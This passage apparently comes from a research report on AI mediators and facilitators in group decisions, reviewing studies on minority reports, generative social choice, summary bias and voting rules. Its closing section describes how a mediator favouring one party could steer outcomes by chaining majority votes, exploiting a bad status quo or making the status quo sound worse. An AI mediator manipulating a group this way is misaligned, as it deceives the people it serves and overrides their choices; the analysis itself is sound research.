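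A slate gives each part of the group its own statement, so the outvoted members' position appears on its own rather than as an exception to someone else's. A decision-maker gets the case for each position but no recommendation.

A majority text with a minority report gives the decision-maker a recommendation, followed by the reasons of those who rejected it. Those reasons warn the decision-maker of possible problems and give D and E a record they can point to if the levy causes the hardship they predicted. But D and E object for different reasons, and a joint report can hide that a change that satisfies one of them might do nothing for the other.

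Some citizens' assemblies publish arguments on both sides. Oregon, for example, uses small citizen panels to review measures on the state ballot. In 2010, 21 of the 24 members of one panel opposed a measure to lengthen prison sentences for some repeat offenders. The state's official voters' pamphlet printed their reasons, along with a separate statement from the three who supported it. Voters then passed the measure, so a pamphlet with only the panel's majority view would have left out the side that most voters took.

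A majority text can also hide divisions among its own supporters. Gudiño-Rosero had AI agents play Swiss lawmakers from six parties and discuss 12 proposals that went to a popular vote. Short statements written to bridge the agents' views generally covered more of the range of opinion within a party than the party's own press release. However, the lawmakers were simulated, and press releases aren't meant to show a party's internal divisions.

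### Writing a slate with a guarantee

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed a method for writing slates that guarantees a place for any large enough group with a shared view. The method uses two kinds of query to a language model.

- A discriminative query predicts how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement, based on what that person has written.
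- A generative query takes a set of people and a number *r*, and asks for a new statement that makes the *r*th-highest rating among them as high as possible. If *r* includes everyone, the model looks for something they can all tolerate. If *r* is 1, it can write for one person and ignore the rest.

With *n* people and *k* statements, each statement stands for *n*/*k* people, with some rounding. The method has three steps.

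1. Ask for the statement that *n*/*k* of the remaining people would rate as highly as possible.
2. Add it to the slate, match it with the *n*/*k* people who would rate it highest, and set those people aside.
3. Repeat until the slate has *k* statements.

Suppose at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some possible statement 5 or higher. The method is then guaranteed to match at least one of them with a statement they rate 5 or higher. Until it sets aside the first of these people, it could still write the statement they all like. It chooses a different one only if *n*/*k* people would rate that one at least as highly, so the first of them it sets aside must get a statement they rate 5 or higher.

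The guarantee for one person applies to any *n*/*k* people within the like-minded group, so fewer than *n*/*k* of them can end up with a statement they rate below 5. It also covers every statement that someone could write, not just those on a prepared list, provided that the model answers both kinds of query perfectly.

### A group split 60, 30 and 10

Suppose a housing association has 100 members. Sixty want the full levy, 30 want a levy with a hardship exemption, and 10 want no levy until a study is done. Each person gives the top rating only to a statement of their own position. The table shows how many statements each camp is sure to get.

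| Length of slate | People per statement | Full levy (60) | Exemption (30) | Study first (10) | Statements not guaranteed to any camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 or 34 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With five statements, three of the first four each represent 20 people who want the full levy, and the other represents 20 who want the exemption. That leaves ten people who want the exemption and ten who want the study, and the last statement has to represent them all. The model might write, "Nobody should have to pay more than they can afford." Both groups could accept that, but a reader wouldn't learn that ten members want to wait for a study.

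A slate of *k* statements guarantees a camp its own statement only if the camp makes up at least 1/*k* of the group. Whoever limits the slate to five statements is therefore accepting, perhaps without realizing it, that a 10 percent minority may be left out. In the five-person cooperative, E is a fifth of the group, so guaranteeing E a statement would take five statements, one for each member, and the mediator could just as well publish the five original opinions.

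Another problem with the ten-statement slate is that its six statements for the full levy could be almost identical. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that a balanced selection of participants' own opinions can contain such repetition, which wastes space when the list has to be short. The obvious remedy is to print the statement once and say that it represents 60 people.

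Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, limit the number of words instead of the number of statements. In their example, nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would include both views but could mislead a reader about how common each is, so their standard gives nine tenths of the space to the view held by nine people.

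If the housing association's report were limited to 100 words, divided in proportion to support, the ten people who want a study would get ten words. "Ten of us cannot pay and want a study first" would use all ten, leaving no room to explain how the levy would affect them. An unfamiliar position often needs more explanation than a popular one. A short report to neighbors should probably give each position the space it needs and print the number of supporters beside it.

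### How well the slates worked

In a pilot on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents and used GPT-4o to turn their answers into five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 residents then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 of these people to each statement to maximize the average rating, and 84 of the 100 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

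Most of that success may have come from the model and the matching rather than the method behind the guarantee. When GPT-4o wrote five statements directly from everyone's answers, the figure was 78. The researchers also looked for groups whose members would all have been better served by a statement on the other slate. The largest such group had five people for the researchers' own slate and nine for the simpler one, both well below the 20 needed to break the guarantee.

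The model's predicted ratings were off by 0.93 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. Boehmer and colleagues prove how far such errors can weaken the guarantee. If predicted ratings can be off by one level, and the model's statements can fall one level short of the best possible, a group could end up three levels worse off than the guarantee promises. The prediction error counts twice because the model can overrate the statement it matches people with and underrate the one they would have preferred.

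They also tested their word-limited version on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. It had the highest average score on all four sets of opinions, although its lead was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level in two of the 16 comparisons with simpler methods. GPT-4o wrote the statements and scored them, using different prompts. None of the people who gave the opinions rated the statements.

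Fish and colleagues suggest a check that any mediator could use. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the finished slate, and the group would reject the slate if the votes on any statement showed that the slate had overlooked a large enough set of people. This relies less on the model's predictions but takes more of everyone's time.

### What summaries leave out

Many organizers will ask a language model to summarize what people wrote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested how well 18 models do this. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people each gave an opinion and judged a summary, and the researchers trained a small model on those judgments to score summaries. One of this model's scores, from 0 to 1, measures how well a summary represents a given person's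 opinion.

To study minorities more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about US tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. On tariffs, summaries represented people who considered themselves a minority less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 points depending on the model. On AI, the gap was about 0.02.

The gap was 0.03 for answers that software flagged as unusual within their side of the tariff question, and 0.04 for those it flagged as unusual within their topic on the AI question. It averaged 0.036 across the original ten questions, compared with 0.001 for people picked at random.

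These gaps are small on a scale from 0 to 1, but they are consistent. The overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differ by only 0.07, so choosing a better model is unlikely to solve the problem. The scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (about 0.5), and the model may be worse at recognizing unusual opinions in a summary, so the gaps could come partly from the scoring.

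The groups picked out by the two methods overlapped by less than 10 percent. Many people who thought they were in a minority had written fairly common things, such as that more data was needed on tariffs. The software flagged answers such as one from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha. Neither method identifies people on the losing side of a vote. D and E might write about the levy in ordinary language and know that others agree with them, so the study can't show how well a summary would cover them.

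The order of the opinions did not seem to matter. When two models summarized 500 and then 1,000 comments, their summaries represented people near the top of the list no better or worse than people near the bottom. The paper's introduction lists sensitivity to order among its findings, but its own test does not support this.

### Accepting a lost vote

Publishing the losing side's view might also make those outvoted more willing to accept the decision as legitimate, which political scientists call losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a display of this kind on 181 people in the United States.

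Participants voted on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for hiring domestic workers. About half had first talked to an AI interviewer for roughly 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a display that placed people along a line according to their predicted support for the proposal. They could click on a person to read about their background and hear clips from their interview, and the software prompted them to look at three people with different views. The researchers assigned both treatments at random, which made four groups of 42 to 48 people.

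Everyone then saw a simulated majority decision that went against their own vote. Afterward they answered questions about whether they trusted the process, would abide by the decision, felt heard, and respected the other participants.

Among people who had not done the interview, the display raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, but that estimate is less certain (p = 0.06). The display did not make people noticeably more curious about the others or more willing to talk to them. It also did not change their support for the policies.

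The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on trust. It also seems to have weakened the effect of the display, which the estimates imply raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had done the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and reacted more strongly to losing. This matters for AI mediators because they usually collect people's views before reporting a result. If E spends an evening explaining the hardship and the levy passes anyway, a good report of everyone's reasons may do little to restore E's trust.

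The experiment can't show which part of the display helped, because the display combined a map of opinion, personal stories and recorded voices. People who didn't see it learned almost nothing about the other participants, so we don't know whether a written minority report would have worked as well. One participant who did see the display still wanted "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass." Nobody had to live with the decisions, and all of them were presented as majority votes, so the results don't show whether reporting dissent matters more under one decision rule than another.

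### Does dissent matter more under majority rule?

The need for a minority report arguably depends on the decision rule. If the full levy passes by majority, D's and E's reasons for opposing it may be lost unless a minority report records them. Under unanimity, an approved proposal has no outvoted members whose views need recording.

This is persuasive for reports published after a proposal passes, but less so when one fails. If E vetoes the levy, A, B, C and D have to live with a leaking roof, and they won't know why unless somebody reports E's reasons. A majority can end up in the same position under a supermajority rule, as happened to the owners who supported the Vancouver garage levy.

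Before the vote, reporting dissent may matter more under unanimity than under majority rule. Under majority rule, A, B and C can pass the full levy without knowing why E objects, and E's reasons change the result only if they persuade one of the three. Under unanimity, the group needs E's agreement, so it has to find out what E would accept. Members redrafting the proposal can do more with "E could accept a levy spread over five years" than with "E opposes the levy".

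Even a unanimous agreement may need a note of reservations, since members sometimes give in because they are exhausted. Before the text becomes final, the mediator could privately ask each member whether they want any concerns recorded. Under majority rule, the same question would mostly bring out objections already clear from the vote.

### Names, anonymity and totals

An objection can help the group redraft a proposal and still harm the person who made it. The mediator could report E's objection in three ways:

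- **Attributed:** "E objects because E cannot afford the levy."
- **Anonymous:** "One member objects because they cannot afford the levy."
- **Aggregated:** "Two members object to what the levy would cost them."

Naming the objector is the most useful approach for bargaining, because the others can ask E what would be affordable and judge whether E's claim is true. It also makes bluffing harder, since a holdout would have to defend the objection to people who know their circumstances. But under unanimity, it shows everyone whom to pressure.

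The mediator can report a member's reason for objecting without naming the member. This works better in an association of 100 than in a cooperative of five, where the objector is easier to identify. Anonymity also protects a holdout who is bluffing as much as it protects E. The mediator could ask to see evidence in private and report that it had done so, though even "the mediator has seen proof of hardship" narrows down who the member might be.

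The junior members in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* found that rewording an objection to hide its source has a drawback too. The researchers thought it safer, at least in their setting, for the AI system to raise its own counterarguments, and would consider relaying private dissent when speaking openly carries a high personal risk. They also found that when the group ignored the system's counterarguments, juniors felt there was less room for their concerns. A mediator that publishes an anonymous objection should therefore ask the group to answer it.

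Totals best protect people from being identified when several share an objection, but they leave out details needed for redrafting. D and E both object to the cost, but a cheaper repair might satisfy D and still be too expensive for E. In a large group, the mediator can publish totals along with typical reasons that don't identify anyone. In the cooperative, reporting that "two members object to the cost" hides little, because everyone can guess which two.

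Under unanimity, the mediator can sometimes avoid the choice by publishing a condition instead of an objection. It could add an exemption for any member whose levy would exceed a set share of their income, without mentioning that anyone had asked for one. But A, B and C may strike out the exemption if they don't know that someone's vote depends on it. The mediator could tell them that the draft is unlikely to pass without the exemption, but that would again reveal that somebody needs it.

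Under majority rule, the others have less reason to pressure E, so E may prefer to sign a minority report, since neighbors are more likely to remember an objection with a name on it. But E could also fear embarrassment more than losing, and the mediator can't tell from the decision rule alone whether E wants to be named.

The person who objects should make the choice. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) recommends letting people review, revise or withhold the system's version of their private input before the group sees it. E's review should include an honest estimate of how easily the neighbors could work out that E wrote it. They may find out later anyway, because E will have to apply for the exemption.

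## Experiments with AI facilitators in live discussion

A facilitator is a mediator that takes part in a live discussion. It can't always stop to ask E how to word an objection. It has to decide within seconds whether to speak, and the others may have moved on before E can correct it. Researchers have tested facilitators on several thousand people, most of them strangers typing to one another for 20 minutes or less. The experiments differ considerably in what the group had to decide and what its members were paid for.

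### Sharing what only some members know

A group can choose badly even when its members together have all the facts they need. Suppose everyone in the cooperative knows the same two reasons for patching the roof, and A, D and E each know a different reason against it. Each of those three sees two reasons for a patch and one against, but the group has two for and three against. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the best option becomes clear only when people pool what they know.

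*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) gave a task of this kind to 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member saw only 14 or 15 of the 30 facts about the cities. If a favorable fact counts as +1 and an unfavorable one as −1, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0 across all 30 facts, but Myloria scored highest on the facts that each member saw.

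Some groups had no facilitator, and some saw a single reminder to share information. In others, the facilitator was either a sixth participant with written instructions or GPT-4o. GPT-4o posted about every 90 seconds. Neither kind of facilitator had the facts.

| Facilitation | Every member raised a fact | Eldoron led on the facts raised | Group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
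| Reminder | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI | 61% | 63% | 23% |

The AI facilitator was good at getting people to speak. Groups with it raised 2.9 more facts than groups with no facilitator and 2.5 more than groups with a human one. It addressed a particular member in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for the human facilitators. Quiet members probably found it hard to ignore messages addressed to them.

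The extra facts did not lead to better decisions, and the differences in the last column could be due to chance. In most groups with an AI facilitator, the facts already in the chat favored Eldoron, yet fewer than a quarter of those groups chose it. People seem to have kept their initial preferences. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that facts about Myloria influenced the choice between the two cities almost twice as much as facts about Eldoron.

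They also had little reason to reopen an early agreement. Everyone earned $3.75 whatever the group chose, and the experiment imposed no voting rule. The researchers counted the majority's option as the group's choice.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three candidates for a university job. The information was again divided so that each member's share pointed to a different candidate. Members did earn a bonus for the right answer, but only if all three voted for it.

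The facilitator ran on GPT-5. When new messages arrived, it rated how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for another candidate, and it intervened only if at least one of these scored above 70 out of 100. It wrote to the whole group in a third of the groups and to each member privately in another third. The rest had no facilitator.

All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups (33 percent) without a facilitator. With either kind of facilitator, all three did so in 26 of 46 groups (57 percent).

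This is a large improvement, but a group counted as successful only if it voted unanimously for the best candidate, so a two-to-one vote for that candidate counted as a failure. Groups with a facilitator were also far more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from groups in which two members would have found the right answer anyway. The number of facts raised also suggests this. Groups without a facilitator raised an average of 1.7 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate. Groups with private facilitation raised 1.9, which is not a reliable difference, but they succeeded as often as groups with shared facilitation, which raised 2.3. Under majority rule, a two-to-one vote would have been enough, and the facilitator's benefit might have been smaller.

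Several differences besides the decision rule could explain why facilitation worked in the experiment that required unanimity and failed in the one that didn't. The two experiments used different tasks, group sizes and models, and only Córdova and colleagues' facilitator chose when to speak and argued against the favorite.

### Dividing money among charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on a task with no right answer. In groups of three, 879 people helped decide how to divide a real $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, a group talked for five minutes about three of the charities, and then each member privately entered a split.

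The group's decision was the average of its members' splits, and groups whose members agreed more closely had more weight in the final division. This is neither majority rule nor unanimity. A member who disagreed still moved the average but reduced the group's weight.

With 204 of the participants, the researchers compared three AI models as facilitators. With the other 675, they compared having no facilitator with two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version summarized the discussion. The other asked questions when it detected a problem, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing too quickly.

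On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 with the summarizing facilitator and 7.1 with the questioning one. The differences were not significant. There was little room for improvement, since more than half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a facilitator could help with the levy, where D and E start far from the others and have much more to lose.

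The facilitators seemed to affect where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received a share 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarizing one. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators, some differences would appear by chance. But both differences were highly significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them.

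The researchers suspect from the transcripts that a facilitator gives a proposal extra weight by repeating its numbers. In one chat, a member wanted to give 40 percent to each of two animal charities and 20 percent to a charity for orphans. Another had given everything to the animal charities but was willing to change. The facilitator repeated both splits. When the first member said that an even split between the animal charities would also be fine, the facilitator put that split to the group and asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans. The group decided to give the orphans' charity nothing.

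Participants preferred having a facilitator to having none, and those who cared more about how the money was divided were even less likely to prefer having none. Many who liked the facilitators said they made the discussion more inclusive. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because members' shares of the conversation were no more equal with a facilitator and people sent 14 messages per discussion instead of 15.

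The illusion may be less widespread than the phrase suggests. The remarks about inclusion came from people explaining why they preferred a facilitator. When the survey asked all participants whether they had felt heard, the average rating was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. The remarks therefore show what supporters liked about the facilitators, not that the average participant felt more included. Either way, a cooperative that only asked its members whether they liked the facilitator would learn little about whether D and E had a fair hearing.

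### One junior and three seniors

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* describes an experiment that gave one member of each group less power, whereas the members of the groups above had equal standing. The researchers put 96 Korean participants into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups had 20 minutes for each of two decisions, whom to promote and which contractor to hire. Written briefings steered the seniors toward the safe option and the junior toward a bold one. The seniors would also decide whether the junior earned a bonus, although in the end everyone received the same pay.

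Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted a counterargument to the prevailing view after every eight messages. In the other half, it also relayed the junior's private messages, reworded as its own. The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Junior's rating | No AI | Counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
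| Comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Felt they influenced the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalized when the AI only made its own arguments. When it also relayed the juniors' arguments, they felt worse on every measure in the table than without AI.

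The "no AI" column pools the juniors from both halves, which hides how different they were at the start. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 groups that appear to be the counterargument half of the same experiment. Their juniors rated their comfort in speaking at 3.67 without AI and 4.08 with it, a rise that could be chance. If these are the same groups, the juniors in the relay half must have started at about 4.83 before falling to 3.17, a larger drop than the table suggests. With only 12 juniors in each half, a few low ratings could shift these averages a lot.

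The channel was designed to protect juniors but left them feeling ignored, because seniors often discounted what the AI posted. One senior told the researchers, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior lost nothing personally when seniors dismissed one of the AI's own counterarguments, but when they dismissed a relayed message, the junior who had written it saw their own point brushed aside and could not defend it very hard without revealing that it was theirs.

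Practical problems made this worse. Juniors had to wait for the AI's next turn, when the conversation might have moved on, and had to follow the public chat while writing private messages. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) argues that designers confuse anonymity with authenticity. Hiding who made an objection can protect that person, but it also denies them credit for it.

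The relay doesn't seem to have increased participation much either. Juniors with the relay typed about 709 characters, compared with 578 for juniors without AI, but they didn't send more messages, and the increase in typing was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The seniors did not know that the relay existed. In a real organization they would probably find out, and might then take the AI's objections more seriously. They might also start guessing which objections came from the junior, which would not be hard with only one junior in the group.

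About 80 percent of the final decisions matched what the seniors wanted. The experiment did not vary the voting rule, so it can't show whether a veto would have helped. If the seniors had needed the junior's vote, they would have had a reason to read the relayed objections carefully, but also a reason to find out who had raised them. Relaying could therefore be more effective under unanimity but do less to protect the junior's anonymity.

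### Reflection before the meeting

An AI facilitator can also work with participants before they meet. In Revel and colleagues' experiment on AI-guided reflection, participants first read about one of three American policies, which were ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring work from Medicaid recipients, and letting the police use live facial recognition in public. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot that asked what they believed, what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed the policy by text in groups of three, but made no decision.

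The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on discussion quality than the groups that watched the video, which means about 62 percent of them did better than the median video group. Groups score higher when their members give reasons, respect the other side's arguments and look for common ground in their messages. All of the benefit seems to have come from groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the difference was 0.38 standard deviations. Writing alone had no detectable effect.

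The same language model ran the chatbot and did the scoring, so its scores might favor the kind of argument the chatbot encourages. However, the researchers compared its scores with another model's and manually checked 108 messages.

Thirty percent of people who used the chatbot changed their rating of the policy before the discussion began, compared with 17 percent of those who watched the video. But by the end of the discussion, average opinion change was about the same in every condition. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that the chatbot steers people. The timing of a vote could still matter, since members who voted right after using the chatbot would have done more of their rethinking than members who had not used it.

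In the cooperative, preparation would take only seven minutes and wouldn't require E to reveal anything to the neighbors. But better arguments do not by themselves give A, B or C a reason to pay for E's exemption. Everyone in each group received the same preparation, so the experiment does not show what would happen if only E prepared.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment on human groups seems to have randomly assigned both an AI mediator and the decision rule. Karpowitz and colleagues randomized the rule and found that it affected how much women spoke, but their groups had no mediator. The experiments with AI facilitators have varied the facilitator but not the rule.

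*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this report's topic. Groups of three did three tasks in random order, each with an AI facilitator. They discussed a policy without having to agree, negotiated how to divide a pool of money, and chose a charity that received a donation only if all three agreed on it. The first 144 groups had facilitators with separate handwritten instructions for each task. A later 154 groups had a facilitator with a single set of instructions, which a language model had developed from the earlier conversations. The later groups reported less friction and felt more comfortable speaking, even though their facilitator spoke about 25 percent less often.

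The tasks differed in whether they required unanimity, so the effect of the decision rule can't be separated from the effect of the task. A facilitator that did better with the charities than with the policy might be better at helping groups reach unanimous decisions, or just better at discussing charities. The researchers also didn't randomly assign groups to the two kinds of facilitator, and they had no groups without a facilitator.

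A better test would keep the task fixed. Groups of five strangers could play the cooperative's members for real money, with each person randomly assigned a position from A to E. Each would privately know their own gain or loss from every option and a few facts about the roof. They could vote for the full levy, the feasibility study or a levy with an exemption. They could also set the size of the exemption, so that a group that needed unanimity could find an option better than the study. If nothing passed, the roof would stay as it was.

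Each group would then get one of two rules, three votes out of five or all five, and one of three kinds of facilitation:

- no facilitator;
- a facilitator that looks for a proposal everyone can accept;
- a facilitator that lists the positions and the reasons for them, and drafts no proposals.

This makes six combinations. Every group should talk for the same length of time, because in the experiment by Puca and colleagues the voting rule also determined when the chat ended. In the first version, the facilitator should not know which rule applies. Otherwise, a difference in results between the rules could come from the participants or from the facilitator changing its approach. Researchers could then tell the facilitator the rule in a second version and measure how much that adds to the difference.

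The researchers would record which proposal passed, what it was worth in total and how the worst-off member did. They would count the private facts that came out and measure how much D and E spoke. To detect pressure, they could compare what D and E said in the chat with what they said in confidence afterward. They could also ask those who lost whether they accepted the result.

The main question is whether the facilitator's effect depends on the voting rule. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. Suppose researchers measure the share of groups that pass a proposal leaving nobody worse off than doing nothing. In an invented example, a facilitator raises this share from 10 to 20 percent under majority rule and from 40 to 70 percent under unanimity. The effect is 10 percentage points under majority rule and 30 under unanimity, so the interaction is 20 points. Comparing only the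 facilitated groups, 70 percent with 20, would combine the interaction with the effect of the rule itself.

There is reason to expect such an interaction. Under majority rule, a facilitator can help E only if A, B or C is willing to give up money, whereas under unanimity it can leave all five better off by finding the right exemption. The facilitator that lists positions might show the opposite pattern. It could help most under majority rule, by making the outvoted members feel understood by the others, while under unanimity it might show everyone whom to pressure.

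Researchers would need many participants to detect whether a facilitator's effect depends on the decision rule. Alsobay and colleagues' AI facilitator had an effect of 0.61 standard deviations on the number of facts raised. Suppose a facilitator had an effect of that size under one rule and none under the other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 85 groups for each rule with a facilitator and 85 without, or 2,550 people in all. If the effect were 0.31 standard deviations, as in the experiment by Revel and colleagues, they would need about 9,800 people.

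The software for this experiment already exists. Both Parisi's and Revel's teams ran their discussions on *Deliberate Lab* (2025), which researchers have also used for an election experiment with 1,000 people in groups of four and for a negotiation with AI mediators. At the $15 an hour that Parisi and colleagues paid, paying 2,550 people for half an hour would cost about $19,000, plus the bonuses that make E's loss real.

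## How much the mediator can steer the outcome under each rule

A facilitator that drafts proposals is what political scientists call an agenda-setter, someone who decides what a group votes on and in what order. In the experiment by Parisi and colleagues, facilitators that only summarized or asked questions seem to have shifted some charities' shares. A mediator set up to reach a particular result could shift the outcome much more, and how much more depends on the decision rule.

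### A chain of majority votes

Suppose Ida, Jon and Kim, the neighbors with the fence, have 100 units of money to share. They start with a split of 34, 33 and 33. A mediator that favors Kim then puts three proposals to a majority vote, one after another.

| Current split (Ida, Jon, Kim) | Proposal | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|
| 34, 33, 33 | 50, 50, 0 | Ida and Jon |
| 50, 50, 0 | 60, 0, 40 | Ida and Kim |
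| 60, 0, 40 | 0, 10, 90 | Jon and Kim |

Each proposal wins two votes to one, and Kim ends up with 90. The mediator could even leave everyone worse off than at the start. If it now proposed 20 for Ida, 20 for Jon and 0 for Kim, wasting the other 60 units, Ida and Jon would vote for that too.

Under unanimity, the first proposal fails because Kim would lose 33. Every other new split also fails, since nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

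McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when a decision has several dimensions, such as how much to spend and who pays, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other. The theorem assumes that small changes in a proposal make only small differences to how members value it, and that no two members' preferences coincide, even locally. McKelvey adds that the chain can reach options that are worse for everyone than some alternative.

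Looking ahead might have helped Ida, whose vote for 50, 50 and 0 eventually left her with nothing, but foresight does not always protect voters. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda-setter that makes one proposal after another, adapts each to the result of the last vote, and cannot make binding promises about later proposals. Voters anticipate all this, yet the agenda-setter gets its favorite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point. The result requires a condition on preferences that holds when a group divides money.

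This power has limits. Feld, Grofman and Miller find in *Limits on Agenda Control* that an agenda-setter can move a group toward the center of its members' positions much more easily than away from it. In the housing cooperative, the four options fit on a single line and the full levy (P) beats all the others, so no order of votes can defeat it. But if the mediator can also redraft who pays what, the choice becomes how to divide a sum of money, and cycles can return.

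The mediator also needs several votes in a row. If the neighbors had to compare the last proposal with the original split, Ida and Jon would reject 0, 10 and 90. In whole units, Kim could then get at most 66, with 34 going to Jon, one more than Jon had at the start.

### A take-it-or-leave-it draft

A mediator who can make only one proposal can still exploit a bad status quo. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) introduced what is now called the setter model, in which an agenda-setter makes a single offer and voters choose between it and the status quo.

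Suppose five owners would ideally spend $10,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000 on repairing a garage. Each accepts any proposal that is at least as close to their ideal as the status quo. The firm that manages the building earns a percentage of the cost and has told the mediator to get the most expensive repair that will pass.

| Votes needed | Highest spending that passes if the default is $0 | If the default is $20,000 |
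|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| 4 of 5 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| 5 of 5 | $20,000 | $20,000 (no change) |

Under majority rule, the mediator needs the vote of the owner who prefers $40,000. If the alternative is no repair, that owner will accept anything up to $80,000, which is as far from $40,000 as zero is. In general, if the decisive owner wants *m* and the status quo is a smaller amount *s*, the mediator can get up to 2*m* − *s*, so the mediator can get more when the status quo is worse for that owner.

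In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The owners have to believe that the only alternative to $80,000 is no repair. If they expect a cheaper draft next week, they have good reason to vote no.

### What a veto leaves to the mediator

Under unanimity, the mediator can't make anyone worse off, in their own judgment, than they are under the status quo. It can still choose among the deals that everyone would accept, and some of these may be very unequal.

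Suppose Ida, Jon and Kim receive 100 units only if all three agree on how to share them. Each gets nothing without a deal, so an offer of 1, 1 and 98 would leave everyone better off, as would 34, 33 and 33. A real person in Ida's position might refuse 1 unit out of anger, but would probably accept a less insulting offer that still favored Kim. The more a group stands to gain from agreeing, the more freedom the mediator has in dividing the gain.

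The protection also depends on the status quo not changing and on members knowing what they are agreeing to. The Camp David talks in September 1978 made both conditions harder to meet.

### One text at Camp David

US President Jimmy Carter brought together Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin. Neither leader would be bound by an agreement he hadn't accepted. Carter used the one-text procedure, which *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, by Simmons, traces to the negotiation scholar Roger Fisher.

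1. The mediator asks each side about its interests and writes a draft.
2. Each side explains what is wrong with the draft, without writing a rival one. *Overview of the One-Text Procedure* says that one drafter or team holds "all drafting authority".
3. The mediator revises the draft and asks for criticism again.
4. When the mediator can't improve the text further, each side says yes or no to it.

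The procedure spares the parties from making concessions directly to each other, and their criticisms reveal what they need. But the drafter controls every version.

The order in which people see a draft can matter. According to the State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, the Americans gave their draft to the Israelis on September 10 and discussed it with them until three in the morning, making some changes. Carter took Sadat through the revised version later that morning, and that evening the Egyptians complained that it retreated from earlier American positions. An AI mediator can avoid this problem by sending everyone the same draft at once and collecting all criticisms before revising it, as the Habermas Machine does.

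Carter also changed what would happen if the talks failed. *Symposium Book Club*, a discussion of a book about the summit, says he threatened both sides with losing their relationship with the United States if they made no concessions. They accepted the twenty-third draft under a deadline he had set. A veto only lets people keep the status quo, so a mediator that can make the status quo worse can pressure them into accepting a deal they would otherwise veto. An AI mediator usually has no such power over a cooperative, but it can make the status quo sound worse than it is.

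The Cairo Review's *Reflections on Camp David at 40* gives the account of William Quandt, a member of Carter's team. Carter told Sadat that Begin would stop building settlements in the West Bank for about a year. Begin's letter had offered only three months, and Carter had rejected it. After the leaders signed, Begin sent the same letter again. Sadat could have refused to sign, but he relied on Carter's description of what Begin had promised.

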